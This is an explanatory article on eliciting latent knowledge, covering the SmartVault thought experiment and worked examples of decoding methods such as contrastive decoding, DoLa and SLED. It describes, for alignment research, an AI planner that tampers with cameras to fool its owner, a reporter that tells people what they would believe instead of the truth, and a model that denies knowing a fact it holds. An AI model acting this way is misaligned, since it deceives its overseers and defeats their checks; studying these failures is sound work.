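# The limits of decoding methods for eliciting latent knowledge

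## The elicitation problem and how language models choose words

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a machine-learning model to report what it knows, even when people cannot check the report. Latent knowledge is information that a model holds, and may use in its predictions, but does not state. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its name and standard form as part of work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Other researchers had raised similar problems under other names over the preceding decade.

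The elicitation problem arises in practice with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model writes by scoring every possible next word or piece of a word, and a separate rule, called a decoding method, then picks one. Decoding methods don't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training, yet some make its answers more factual. One explanation is that the model already had the better answer and ordinary decoding failed to bring it out. If so, decoding might also help where nobody can tell a better answer from a worse one, the harder case for which Christiano and his co-authors designed their main example.

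### The SmartVault

The example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner cannot work out how to run it, so an AI system does. The main part of the system is a predictor, a model that infers what is happening and, given the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, forecasts the footage that would follow. The owner cannot understand most of the action sequences but can watch the forecast and judge whether it looks good. Another model learns to imitate those judgements, and the system searches for actions whose forecasts that model rates highly.

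This kind of search finds plans that look good on camera. Some may protect the diamond, but others may swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. Adding cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour it, but they don't rely on it. A clever enough plan might defeat every sensor at once, and an owner who must keep adding sensors to guard against the security system itself is in an unstable position.

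They propose asking the system instead. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond *because* somebody will tamper with the camera, then the predictor's computation must represent the tampering somewhere. They therefore give the system a second output, the reporter, which answers questions about what the predictor knows and shares the part of the computation that infers what is happening. The owner can then ask whether the diamond is still on its pedestal and reject any plan for which the answer is no, without understanding how the theft worked.

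Training the reporter to answer requires questions with reliable answers, which people can supply only for situations they understand, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering it attempts is obvious. The hope is that a reporter trained on these easy cases will continue to answer honestly in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, since the predictor already has an understanding of the situation, and translating it into human language may be the natural way to answer.

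A reporter that does this is a direct translator. It answers by translating the predictor's model of the world into human terms. The predictor might record what occupies each point in space, whereas the owner thinks in terms of a single variable, the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and gives the corresponding human value.

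Another reporter, the human simulator, would do equally well in training. It answers as a person would who saw only the footage, the actions and the forecast, and ignores everything else the predictor has worked out. A table in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* pairs one camera image with two states of the room. If the diamond is in place, both reporters answer "Yes" when asked whether it is still on the pedestal. If the diamond is gone but the image is unchanged, the direct translator answers "No" and the human simulator still answers "Yes".

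Training cannot distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Let $d(x)$ be the direct translator's answer in situation $x$, and $s(x)$ the human simulator's. People write the training labels, so the label is always $s(x)$. They label only situations they understand, where $s(x) = d(x)$ as long as the predictor is also right. Both reporters therefore answer every training question correctly and have the same training loss, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce. Their answers differ only in situations outside the training set. If a labeller mistakenly marks a stolen diamond as safe, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

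Christiano and colleagues consider whether better data could favour an honest reporter over one that simulates a human. They propose letting one person run the vault, tamper with it in ways that a second person watching the footage would miss, and then label the result. A reporter that simulates the second person gets some of these labels wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks for every software flaw the operator might have exploited, gets them all right and would still miss an attack that relied on physics unknown to any human. AI assistants could teach the labellers more, which would extend this limit but not remove it. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that teaching people everything the predictor has learned would take much more computation than training the predictor did.

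The SmartVault argument concerns the worst case. One side proposes a training strategy, the other describes a possible situation in which it fails, and a single coherent failure is enough to reject the strategy. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not claim that training would produce a human simulator. It says it is not obvious whether gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's weights, would find that reporter or the other one. The example therefore doesn't estimate how often real systems would go wrong, but it does show that a perfect record on checkable questions is compatible with either reporter.

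The argument also depends on what it means for a model to "know" something. Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a relevant failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows that it is wrong. Their best sign of such knowledge is that the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while its answers deny that the event happened. A diamond quickly exchanged for a fake counts as stolen, but they do not need to decide borderline cases, such as a diamond whose atoms somebody replaces one at a time over many years.

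### From context to next token

A language model reads a stretch of text, called the context, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector at every position using the text up to that point. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has 126 layers, and each of its hidden states consists of 16,384 numbers. These vectors carry everything the model has computed about the context from one layer to the next.

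After the last layer the model multiplies the final hidden state by an output matrix, which holds one column of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The product is one score per token, and these scores are the logits. They can be negative and they do not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. For a token $i$ with logit $u_i$,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

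where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate this with the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The third column below gives the intermediate step.

| Token | Logit $u$ | $e^{u}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 |
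| your | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

The third column sums to about 7.49, and dividing each entry by that total gives the fourth column. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all four logits would not change the probabilities.

A decoding method then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, which here is "all". Sampling at random according to the probabilities gives "all" 44% of the time and "that" 8%. A decoding method can also alter the scores before it chooses. Adding 0.4 to the logit of "the" would move it ahead of "all", with a probability of about 0.42 against 0.38, without changing anything inside the model.

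The chosen token then joins the context and the model runs again. Answering a question works the same way. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a likely first token, and once it is added, "Darwin" becomes the likely next one. An early choice therefore affects everything after it. A decoding method cannot change the model's weights or the hidden states it computes for a given context, but the tokens the method picks determine which contexts the model processes next.

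### One network in both roles

In the SmartVault, the predictor and the reporter are different parts, and the designers add the reporter to answer questions. An ordinary language model has no separate part trained to report what the rest contains. The same hidden states carry the information the network has computed about the world and produce, through the output matrix, the scores for its answer.

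Training does not push the model towards truth either. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. Its loss at each position is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the actual next token. In the example, the loss is about 0.8 if the text continues with "all" and about 2.5 if it continues with "that". Gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Because the target is always what somebody wrote, the model lowers its loss by predicting falsehoods where people often write them.

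A pretrained model closely resembles the human simulator, but not exactly. The human simulator reproduces the conclusion of one observer with limited evidence, while a pretrained model reproduces the habits of a very large number of writers, some of them experts. Both have the same weakness, which is that they answer as people would even where the network contains better information.

After teaching a model to follow instructions, developers usually train it on human preferences. People compare two possible replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) explain in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that training by imitation can reproduce human errors, and that training on human ratings can leave in place errors that raters cannot detect. They attribute the problem to the training objective rather than the model's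 abilities, so they doubt that larger models alone would fix it.

There is less reason to think that a language model represents the better answer than there was for the SmartVault predictor, which could not forecast the footage correctly without representing the tampering. The truth helps a language model only to the extent that it helps to predict text or to earn approval. Burns and colleagues argue that this happens often enough for models to develop internal representations related to truth, and they offer some evidence. They put wrongly answered questions before a new question, expecting models to imitate the wrong answers. Most of their models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. On the same questions, the accuracy of a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states, went from 82.1% to 83.8%. In that model, at least, the misleading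 text changed the answers more than it changed the information available inside. The questions were ordinary ones with known answers, so the result is weak evidence about cases that humans cannot check.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still starts from the same picture. It restates ELK for language models as the hypothesis that a model has internal features that track the truth, while its outputs suit what an evaluator can currently observe. The paper proposes changing how models are trained. Using a decoding method is a more modest intervention and requires much less compute, because it starts from a finished model.

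### What a decoding method would have to achieve

Suppose the weights of a trained language model are fixed. At each step the model produces logits, and anyone with access to its internals can also read its hidden states. A decoding method uses some or all of this information to choose a token. Is there a decoding method that makes the model answer as a direct translator would, even on questions that people cannot check? If so, could anyone identify that method using feedback only from the questions that people can check?

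Discussions of decoding often conflate eliciting latent knowledge with easier goals. One worthwhile goal is to reduce factual errors, and anyone can measure progress towards it by checking answers against a reference source. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. A decoding method that produces "Canberra" more often has met this goal, whether it brought out something the model had learned or penalised the most obvious word and happened to produce the right one.

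Getting a model to state facts that it holds but omits is a more specific aim. It requires evidence about the model as well as about Australia. That evidence might be a probe that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one, or travel advice in which the same model sends visitors to Canberra to see the parliament. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) studies a deliberately constructed version of the problem, and defines secret knowledge as knowledge that an AI possesses but does not explicitly verbalise. One of the paper's models gives replies that fit a female user, yet denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Because the experimenters put that fact into the model themselves, they can tell at once whether an elicitation technique has recovered it.

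ELK also aims for honest answers to questions that nobody can check. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) focuses on these hard-to-verify cases, where people have no grounds to trust the output, and looks for patterns in a network's activations that track the true state of the world. Success with "Canberra" does not by itself show that a method will work in these cases, because a human simulator modelled on a well-informed person would also answer "Canberra".

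A model can also be honest but inaccurate. A direct translator reports whatever the predictor has concluded, so if the predictor is wrong about what happened in the vault, the honest report will be wrong too. A decoding method could therefore make a model more honest without changing its score on a factual test, or raise the score without making the model more honest.

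## How decoding methods reweight tokens

Some decoding methods use only the final token probabilities, so anyone can apply them to a model that returns all of those probabilities. Others also read the hidden states of earlier layers, so they can use information that the network computes there but that may not appear in the final probabilities.

### Temperature and nucleus sampling

The simplest adjustment is temperature. It divides every logit by a positive number $\tau$ before the softmax:

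$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most probable tokens, and a temperature above 1 spreads it more evenly. For the context "So long and thanks for", a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and lowers that of "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. A temperature of 2 instead lowers "all" to 0.35 and raises "that" to 0.15. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, so greedy decoding gives the same text at any temperature.

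Nucleus sampling removes the unlikely tokens instead. It ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the fewest top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $p$, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and samples from them. With a threshold of 0.7, the tokens kept after "So long and thanks for" are "all" and "the", whose probabilities total 0.77 and are rescaled to 0.57 and 0.43. With a threshold of 0.9, "your" is also kept.

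Factual-nucleus sampling, which Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, lowers the threshold over the course of each sentence. At the $t$-th token of a sentence the threshold is

$$p_t = \max(\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1})$$

where $\lambda$ is a decay factor below 1 and $\omega$ is a floor. The threshold returns to $p$ when a new sentence begins. Lee and colleagues reasoned that randomness does more harm late in a sentence, where the earlier words have narrowed down what can truthfully follow, than at the start, where many continuations are acceptable. If $p$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.9 and $\omega$ is 0.3, the threshold falls from 0.9 at the first token to 0.81 at the second, and reaches the floor at the twelfth. By then nucleus sampling would keep only "all" in the example above.

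None of these methods can move a token above one that the model ranks higher. They can make text more accurate by reducing the chance of sampling improbable tokens, which helps when the model's most probable token is correct. If that token is wrong, lowering the temperature or the threshold makes the error more likely.

### Contrasting a stronger model with a weaker one

Contrastive decoding (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, *Contrastive Decoding*, 2022) can change the ranking of tokens. It runs two language models on the same context, a large "expert" and a small "amateur". One pair in the paper is OPT-13B, with 13 billion weights, and OPT-125M, with 125 million. At each step, the method favours tokens to which the expert gives much more probability than the amateur does.

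Li and colleagues designed this method to improve the quality of long passages, and factual accuracy was a secondary benefit. Text chosen for maximum probability tends to be short and repetitive, while sampled text tends to drift off topic. Small models have these faults more than large ones, so subtracting the small model's scores should remove some of the faults and keep what the large model does better, including recalling facts that only it has learned. In their main example, the text already mentions Honolulu and Hawaii, and the large model gives substantial probability to repeating those names. It gives the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1. The small model also gives the repeated names high probability, but it gives "1961" far less than the large model does, so the subtraction puts "1961" ahead.

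The measure of contrast is the log-ratio $\ln p_{\text{strong}}(x) - \ln p_{\text{weak}}(x)$ for each token $x$. Used alone, it can give absurd tokens high scores, because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be very large. In the same example, the large model gives the token "NetMessage" a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ and the small model gives it $8 \times 10^{-14}$. Both probabilities are negligible, yet the token's log-ratio of about 10.6 is the highest of all. The measure can also give low scores to tokens that are obviously right. "Unicorn" consists of the two tokens "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both models give "orn" a probability near 0.99. The log-ratio is then only 0.0006, lower than that of many bad continuations.

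The plausibility cutoff deals with both. It excludes every token whose probability under the large model is less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the top token's probability. The full score is

$$
\text{score}(x) =
\begin{cases}
\ln \dfrac{p_{\text{strong}}(x)}{p_{\text{weak}}(x)} & \text{if } p_{\text{strong}}(x) \ge \alpha \max_w p_{\text{strong}}(w) \\
-\infty & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 throughout. "NetMessage" fails this test by a wide margin. After "unic", the cutoff is about 0.099 and the remaining tokens share a probability of only 0.01, so "orn" is the only candidate and is chosen whatever its score. In general, when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the large model gives its top token a probability above about 0.91, no other token can pass. Contrastive decoding then chooses the same token as greedy decoding, so the contrast can affect the choice only when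 the large model is less certain.

Li and colleagues want to find the passage with the greatest total contrast, but there are far too many possible passages to search, so they use beam search. At each step, this method extends a few promising partial texts (five in their experiments) by one token each and keeps only the best few results.

The choice of weaker model determines what the method subtracts. Li and colleagues use the smallest model in the same family, which makes errors similar to the large model's, only more often. An extremely crude model, such as one that counts short word sequences, works badly because its errors have too little in common with the large model's. Li and colleagues also let the small model see less of the context, so it has little basis for staying on topic and the contrast rewards tokens that fit the earlier text. A weaker model that gave every token the same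 probability would subtract the same amount from every score, leaving the large model's ranking unchanged. This special case also matters for methods that contrast layers.

Li and colleagues also interpret the score using an idea from the study of conversation. A good speaker tells a listener things that are relevant and true but that the listener could not have predicted. The large model resembles a knowledgeable speaker and the small model a less informed listener, and the score favours tokens that are plausible under the large model but unexpected under the small one. However, the formula does not measure truth. If the large model has learned a falsehood that the small model has not, the contrast will promote it in the same way as a fact.

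### DoLa and the early-exit readout

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), short for "Decoding by Contrasting Layers", is the standard example of layer-contrastive decoding. It takes the weaker set of predictions from an earlier layer of the same model and compares them with the predictions from the last layer.

An ordinary language model applies its output matrix only to the final hidden state. DoLa applies the same matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer and then takes the softmax. If $h^{(j)}$ is the hidden state after layer $j$ and $\phi$ stands for multiplication by the output matrix, the early-exit readout is

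$$q_j(x) = \text{softmax}\big(\phi(h^{(j)})\big)_x$$

For the last layer, $N$, this readout is the model's usual distribution $q_N$. The model isn't trained to make its earlier hidden states readable this way, but they have the same length as the final one and change gradually, because each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. The readout therefore often produces recognisable words. However, its matrix was fitted to the last layer, so the readout may miss information that an earlier layer stores in another form.

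DoLa then selects one earlier layer to contrast with the last, and it makes a new selection for every token. The criterion is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $A = \tfrac12(P+Q)$, it is

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{A(x)} + \tfrac12 \sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{A(x)}$$

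The result ranges from 0 for identical distributions to $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for distributions with no token in common. DoLa picks the candidate layer $M$ whose readout diverges most from $q_N$. Chuang and colleagues reason that the model changed its prediction substantially after that layer, and so is more likely to have added factual information between layers $M$ and $N$.

They based this on observations of LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model, answering a question about the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize. When the next token belonged to the name "Wole Soyinka" or the year 1986, readouts from the upper layers still differed sharply from the final prediction. For words such as "was" and "the", and for phrases copied from the question, the difference was very small by the middle layers. The model's prediction seemed to settle early for easy tokens and to keep changing in later layers when the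 answer depended on a fact.

Chuang and colleagues divide the layers into two to four blocks and restrict the search to every second layer in one block. LLaMA-7B has two blocks, layers 0 to 15 and layers 16 to 31, where layer 0 is the input before any processing. They choose between the blocks by testing them on questions with known answers. The rest of the procedure uses no labels, but this choice depends on questions that people can check.

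Finally, DoLa scores each token with the log-ratio from contrastive decoding, using the last layer in place of the strong model and layer $M$ in place of the weak one:

$$
F(x) =
\begin{cases}
\ln \dfrac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)} & \text{if } q_N(x) \ge \alpha \max_w q_N(w) \\
-\infty & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Since the exponential of a log-ratio is the ratio, the new probability of a token that passes the cutoff is $q_N(x)/q_M(x)$ divided by the sum of this ratio over all tokens that pass. Chuang and colleagues again set $\alpha$ to 0.1. They add a penalty on repeated tokens because the contrast sometimes made the model repeat earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning.

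### The capital of Washington State

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the method with the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia, although Seattle is much better known. In their example, "Seattle" has a high probability at every layer, presumably because it is a plausible kind of word in that position, while the probability of "Olympia" grows in the higher layers. The table below uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic.

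| Token | Early layer $q_M$ | Final layer $q_N$ | Ratio $q_N/q_M$ | Probability after the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Olympia | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4.00 | 0.83 |
| Tacoma | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.00 | excluded |

Greedy decoding from the final layer answers "Seattle". Lowering the temperature would only strengthen that answer.

DoLa first chooses the candidate layer that diverges most from the final layer. If all tokens outside the table count as a single token, the divergence between the early and final layers is about 0.08. Suppose another candidate layer gave Seattle 0.52, Olympia 0.37 and Tacoma 0.03. Its divergence from the final layer would be less than 0.001, so DoLa would choose the early layer.

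Next, the cutoff removes tokens whose final probability is below 0.05, a tenth of the top final probability of 0.50. Seattle and Olympia pass, but Tacoma, at 0.03, does not. Without the cutoff, Tacoma's ratio of 1 would have ranked it above Seattle only because its small probability did not fall between the two layers. If its early probability had been 0.003, its ratio would have been 10, and it would have ranked above Olympia too.

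The ratios of the two remaining tokens add up to 4.83. Dividing each ratio by that total gives Olympia a probability of about 0.83 and Seattle about 0.17. Olympia is now the more likely token, although it was second in the final layer, because its probability quadrupled between the layers while Seattle's fell slightly.

Now suppose Olympia's final probability were 0.04 and Seattle's were still 0.50. The cutoff would still be 0.05, so DoLa would exclude Olympia and the model could not give the right answer. With an early probability of 0.10, Olympia would also have lost on its ratio, but DoLa would exclude it even if its early probability were 0.001 and its ratio therefore 40. The cutoff that keeps "NetMessage" out of the output also removes a correct token when the last layer gives it too low a probability.

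Chuang and colleagues expect accuracy to improve because different layers encode different kinds of information. They cite research which found that the lower layers of such networks mostly encode features like parts of speech while the higher layers encode more of the meaning, and other research which changed the facts a model states by editing particular layers. They also suggest that next-word training may teach a model to reproduce superficial patterns instead of recalling facts, though they acknowledge that the causes of false statements are not fully understood. On this account, "Seattle" comes from a superficial pattern and "Olympia" from knowledge that the higher layers add, so subtracting the early prediction should reduce the pattern's influence while preserving that knowledge.

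The formula measures only how much a token's probability has grown. If the two cities in the table are swapped, so that Olympia's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.50 and Seattle's rises from 0.10 to 0.40, DoLa replaces the correct answer, "Olympia", with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.83. Whether DoLa helps is therefore an empirical question that depends on how often the true answer is the one whose probability rises in the later layers.

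### SLED and the estimated latent distribution

*SLED* (Self Logits Evolution Decoding; Zhang, Juan and colleagues, 2024) uses all the early layers and makes a smaller correction. It distinguishes what a model "knows" from what it "tells", and proposes estimating the former from how the logits change from layer to layer. The paper calls this estimate the latent distribution. A high value for a token in this distribution does not by itself establish that the model holds the corresponding fact.

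The derivation uses the gradient of the training loss with respect to the logits, which points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. If the correct next token is $i$, training changes the model to raise the logit of $i$ and lower the others. At an early layer $n$, the gradient is proportional to $q_n - e_i$, where $q_n$ is the layer's readout and $e_i$ is a list with 1 at token $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Moving the logits against this gradient makes token $i$ more probable.

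Zhang and colleagues treat the change in logits from layer $n$ to the last layer $N$ as if it were a step of gradient descent. Training adjusts the final logits directly, so they should be closer to the right answer than earlier ones, and the difference $u^{(n)} - u^{(N)}$ should point roughly along the gradient. The gradient depends on which token is right, so SLED looks for the token whose gradient best matches this difference.

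First, for each early layer and each candidate token, SLED computes the cosine similarity between the observed difference in logits and the gradient for that token. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and negative when they point in opposing ones. SLED replaces negative values with 0 and squares the rest, which widens the gaps between them:

$$c_i^{(n)} = \Big[\max\big(\cos(u^{(n)} - u^{(N)},\; q_n - e_i),\; 0\big)\Big]^2$$

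Second, it adds up the values for each token over all early layers and divides by the grand total:

$$m_i = \frac{\sum_n c_i^{(n)}}{\sum_n \sum_j c_j^{(n)}}$$

The numbers $m_i$ form the latent distribution. A layer contributes larger values when its change in logits more closely fits some token's gradient.

Third, SLED takes one step of gradient descent on the final logits, moving the output distribution towards the latent one:

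$$\tilde{u}_i = u^{(N)}_i - \frac{\gamma}{\tau}(p_i - m_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's ordinary final probability, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\gamma$ is the step size. A token's score rises if the latent distribution gives it more probability than the model's own output does, and falls if it gives it less. The step changes the scores for only one token choice. To save computation, SLED updates only the $k$ tokens with the highest final logits and sets the other logits to a very low value such as −1000, which effectively excludes those tokens.

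This example combines the steps using the invented numbers for Washington State. It uses the single early layer from the table, keeps the three tokens, sets $\tau$ and $\gamma$ to 1, and uses log probabilities as logits. The differences between early and final logits are 0.18 for Seattle, −1.39 for Olympia and 0 for Tacoma. Olympia's gradient, (0.60, −0.90, 0.03), has a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with these differences. The similarities for Seattle and Tacoma are negative and are set to 0, so the latent distribution assigns all its probability to Olympia. The step then raises Olympia's logit by 0.60 and lowers Seattle's by 0.50 and Tacoma's by 0.03. After the softmax, the probabilities are 0.69 for Olympia, 0.29 for Seattle and 0.03 for Tacoma.

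If Olympia's final probability were 0.04, SLED would still include it if it was among the top $k$ tokens. But at this step size, even a latent distribution that put all its probability on Olympia would not make it the most likely token. Olympia would reach about 0.24, and Seattle would still have about 0.69. One step can move a logit only a limited distance because each $p_i - m_i$ lies between −1 and 1.

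Zhang and colleagues limited the correction on purpose. They argue that the latent distribution is only an estimate and may be wrong, whereas the final logits come directly from training on real text. Their step size sets the balance between the two. DoLa instead ranks the tokens that pass its cutoff by the ratio alone. Zhang and colleagues also regard DoLa's choice of a single layer as a weakness. If the most divergent layer were the best one to contrast, choosing from more candidate layers should improve the results, but it made the results worse in both their experiments and DoLa's.

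They tested the main assumption in two ways, each time treating the actual next token in a text as the correct one. On 200 true statements, the final layer's predictions were closer to the text than those of any earlier layer in three LLaMA 2 models. Over thousands of tokens, the difference in logits mostly had a positive cosine similarity with the true gradient. These results support the assumption on average. But factual errors occur when the final layer's top-ranked token is wrong, and an average over mostly easy tokens is weak evidence of the direction of change in those cases.

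Two of SLED's designers, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), later gave a simplified description of the algorithm in *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*. They describe it as a weighted average of the predictions from all layers. In one example, a model is asked for the capital of British Columbia, and its final layer may favour the better-known Vancouver over the correct answer, Victoria. Another example is a word problem about buying six toys at ten tokens each with a 10% discount. After "6 x 10", an ordinary model tends to write "=", following a common pattern in arithmetic, and omits the discount. Rashtchian and Juan report that many intermediate layers predict a second multiplication sign instead, and that SLED uses this to arrive at 54.

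That explanation places the better answer in the middle layers, where the last layer overrides it. DoLa places the better answer in the upper layers and the superficial one in the lower layers. SLED's equations are closer to DoLa's account, since they average estimates derived from the change between each layer and the last, not the early predictions themselves. Both accounts could be right for different tokens, but they don't give a single general reason why comparing layers should bring out facts.

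### Choosing layers and deciding when to contrast

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) later questioned, in *PruneCD*, whether early-exit readouts are informative enough to contrast with the full model's output. Using 1,000 trivia questions, they measured the entropy of the full model's output and of the readouts that DoLa selects in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Entropy, $-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)$, is low when a few tokens have most of the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The average was 1.37 for the full model and 11.75 for the early-exit readouts. The maximum for this model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is about 11.76, so the readouts were almost uniform. On average, fewer than one of a readout's top 25 tokens was also among the full model's top 25.

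DoLa's selection rule may help to produce this outcome. When the final layer's prediction is concentrated on a few tokens, a uniform distribution over 128,000 tokens has a Jensen-Shannon divergence from it close to the maximum of 0.69. The rule will therefore select an empty readout over one that contains a plausible wrong answer, such as the early layer in the Washington example. As in the special case that Li and colleagues describe, subtracting a uniform distribution leaves the final ranking unchanged. Chuang and colleagues worked with the first LLaMA models, so the measurement doesn't show that those models' readouts were equally empty, but the Seattle and Olympia explanation may not describe what DoLa does in a newer model.

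PruneCD instead builds its weaker model by skipping selected layers and running all the others, including the last. To choose which layers to skip, Yu and colleagues remove one layer at a time, measure how much the model's accuracy falls on questions with known answers, and select the layers whose removal lowers it most. In a preliminary test that skipped eight middle layers, the weaker model's predictions had an average entropy of 2.27, and an average of 15.5 of its top 25 tokens matched those of the full model. The method then compares two usable predictions, one of which is made without the layers that seemed to matter most for factual answers.

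Other variants keep the early-exit readouts but use them differently. *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (Das, Jin et al., 2024) chooses the lower layer by its entropy, so the choice no longer depends on the final layer. It also extends the trend in important tokens' probabilities past the last layer, on the view that the last layer is not always the most reliable. *DeLTa* (He, Takase et al., 2025) fits a straight line to the logits across layers and uses it to adjust the next-token probabilities. In the search for better signals, *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, and *TRACE* (2026) uses evidence from across the layers.

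Applying the contrast at every token can also do harm. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics problem in which the model should begin by restating the information in the question. DoLa makes it start calculating in the first sentence, and later tokens build on that mistake. The paper's method trains a small additional model to decide at each step whether to use the contrast or the ordinary final-layer prediction. The large model's weights stay fixed, but the additional model learns from texts in which every token is labelled for whether the contrast was appropriate. The training reward is 1 point for correctly using the contrast, 2 for correctly leaving it off, −1 for using it unnecessarily and −5 for failing to use it when needed. The additional model's decisions on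 new questions therefore depend on what it learned from cases in which somebody could already tell a better continuation from a worse one.

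## What the formal argument shows about reachable answers and the two reporters

Decoding methods can usually produce the right answer, even though they can only choose among tokens that a model has already scored. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, because $e^{u}$ is positive for any logit $u$. The probability of a longer text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also above zero. Sampling without a cutoff could therefore produce a full and accurate account of how a thief took the diamond from the SmartVault. Nucleus sampling, DoLa and SLED discard most of the vocabulary at each step, but a user can relax those limits.

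Picking out the right answer is the harder task. A sentence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.01, has a probability of $10^{-40}$, and random sampling would not find it in any realistic time. Even if sampling did produce the sentence, somebody would have to recognise it among a vast number of false accounts. Picking one answer out of $N$ takes up to $\log_2 N$ bits of information, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question and about 17 bits for a single token from a vocabulary of 128,000. Those bits can come from the model's scores, its hidden states, a second model or the person who designs the decoding rule, but in the elicitation problem that person does not have them.

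### Why the right answer may not appear

Sometimes no words exist for what a model has worked out. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions using unfamiliar principles of social change that never refer to what individual people believe or want. They worry more about models whose workings do not break down into anything a person would recognise as a concept. A decoding method could print any string of letters, but no short string would convey such knowledge to a reader today.

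They set this difficulty aside and ask only for answers to questions that already make sense to people. In one example, Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7", but tiny machines in his brain have influenced the choice in a way nobody could understand. They would accept "randomness" as the explanation, because people have no better one. In another example, Bob says that the capital of France is Paris, but a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts. The explanation "he learned the answer in school" is then plainly false, and they want an AI that understands the situation not to give it.

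In other cases, words for the true answer exist, but the model scores another answer higher, as when "Olympia" has a final probability of 0.04 and "Seattle" has 0.50. Decoding can help most in these cases, provided that something in the scores or hidden states distinguishes the true answer from the popular one.

A model may also favour the right words, such as "Canberra", only because people would say them. Christiano and his co-authors thought language models might become harder to understand as they reached and passed human abilities. If so, it would become less clear whether a model was using words to explain its own beliefs or to predict what a person would say.

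A yes-or-no question avoids the problem of answers that people have no words for. The owner can ask whether the diamond is still on its pedestal and understand a "yes" or "no" without understanding an attack that exploits unknown physics. The model may still rank the wrong answer higher, or rank the right one higher for a reason that fails when people are fooled.

### Two scenes with the same footage

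The Alignment Research Center used a pair of scenes to compare reporters, and the same pair shows what a decoding method can and cannot do. Applying the pair to decoding is a reconstruction, and the probabilities are invented. In one scene, nobody has touched anything and the diamond is on its pedestal. In the other, the diamond has been stolen, but a hacked camera shows the same footage. The vault took different actions in the two scenes, so the model's hidden states differ, but the actions are too complicated for a person to follow.

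The owner asks a language model that behaves as a human simulator whether the diamond is still there. A person watching the footage would be equally confident in both scenes, so the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and "no" 0.05 in both. Greedy decoding outputs "yes" each time, which is correct when the diamond is untouched and wrong when it has been stolen.

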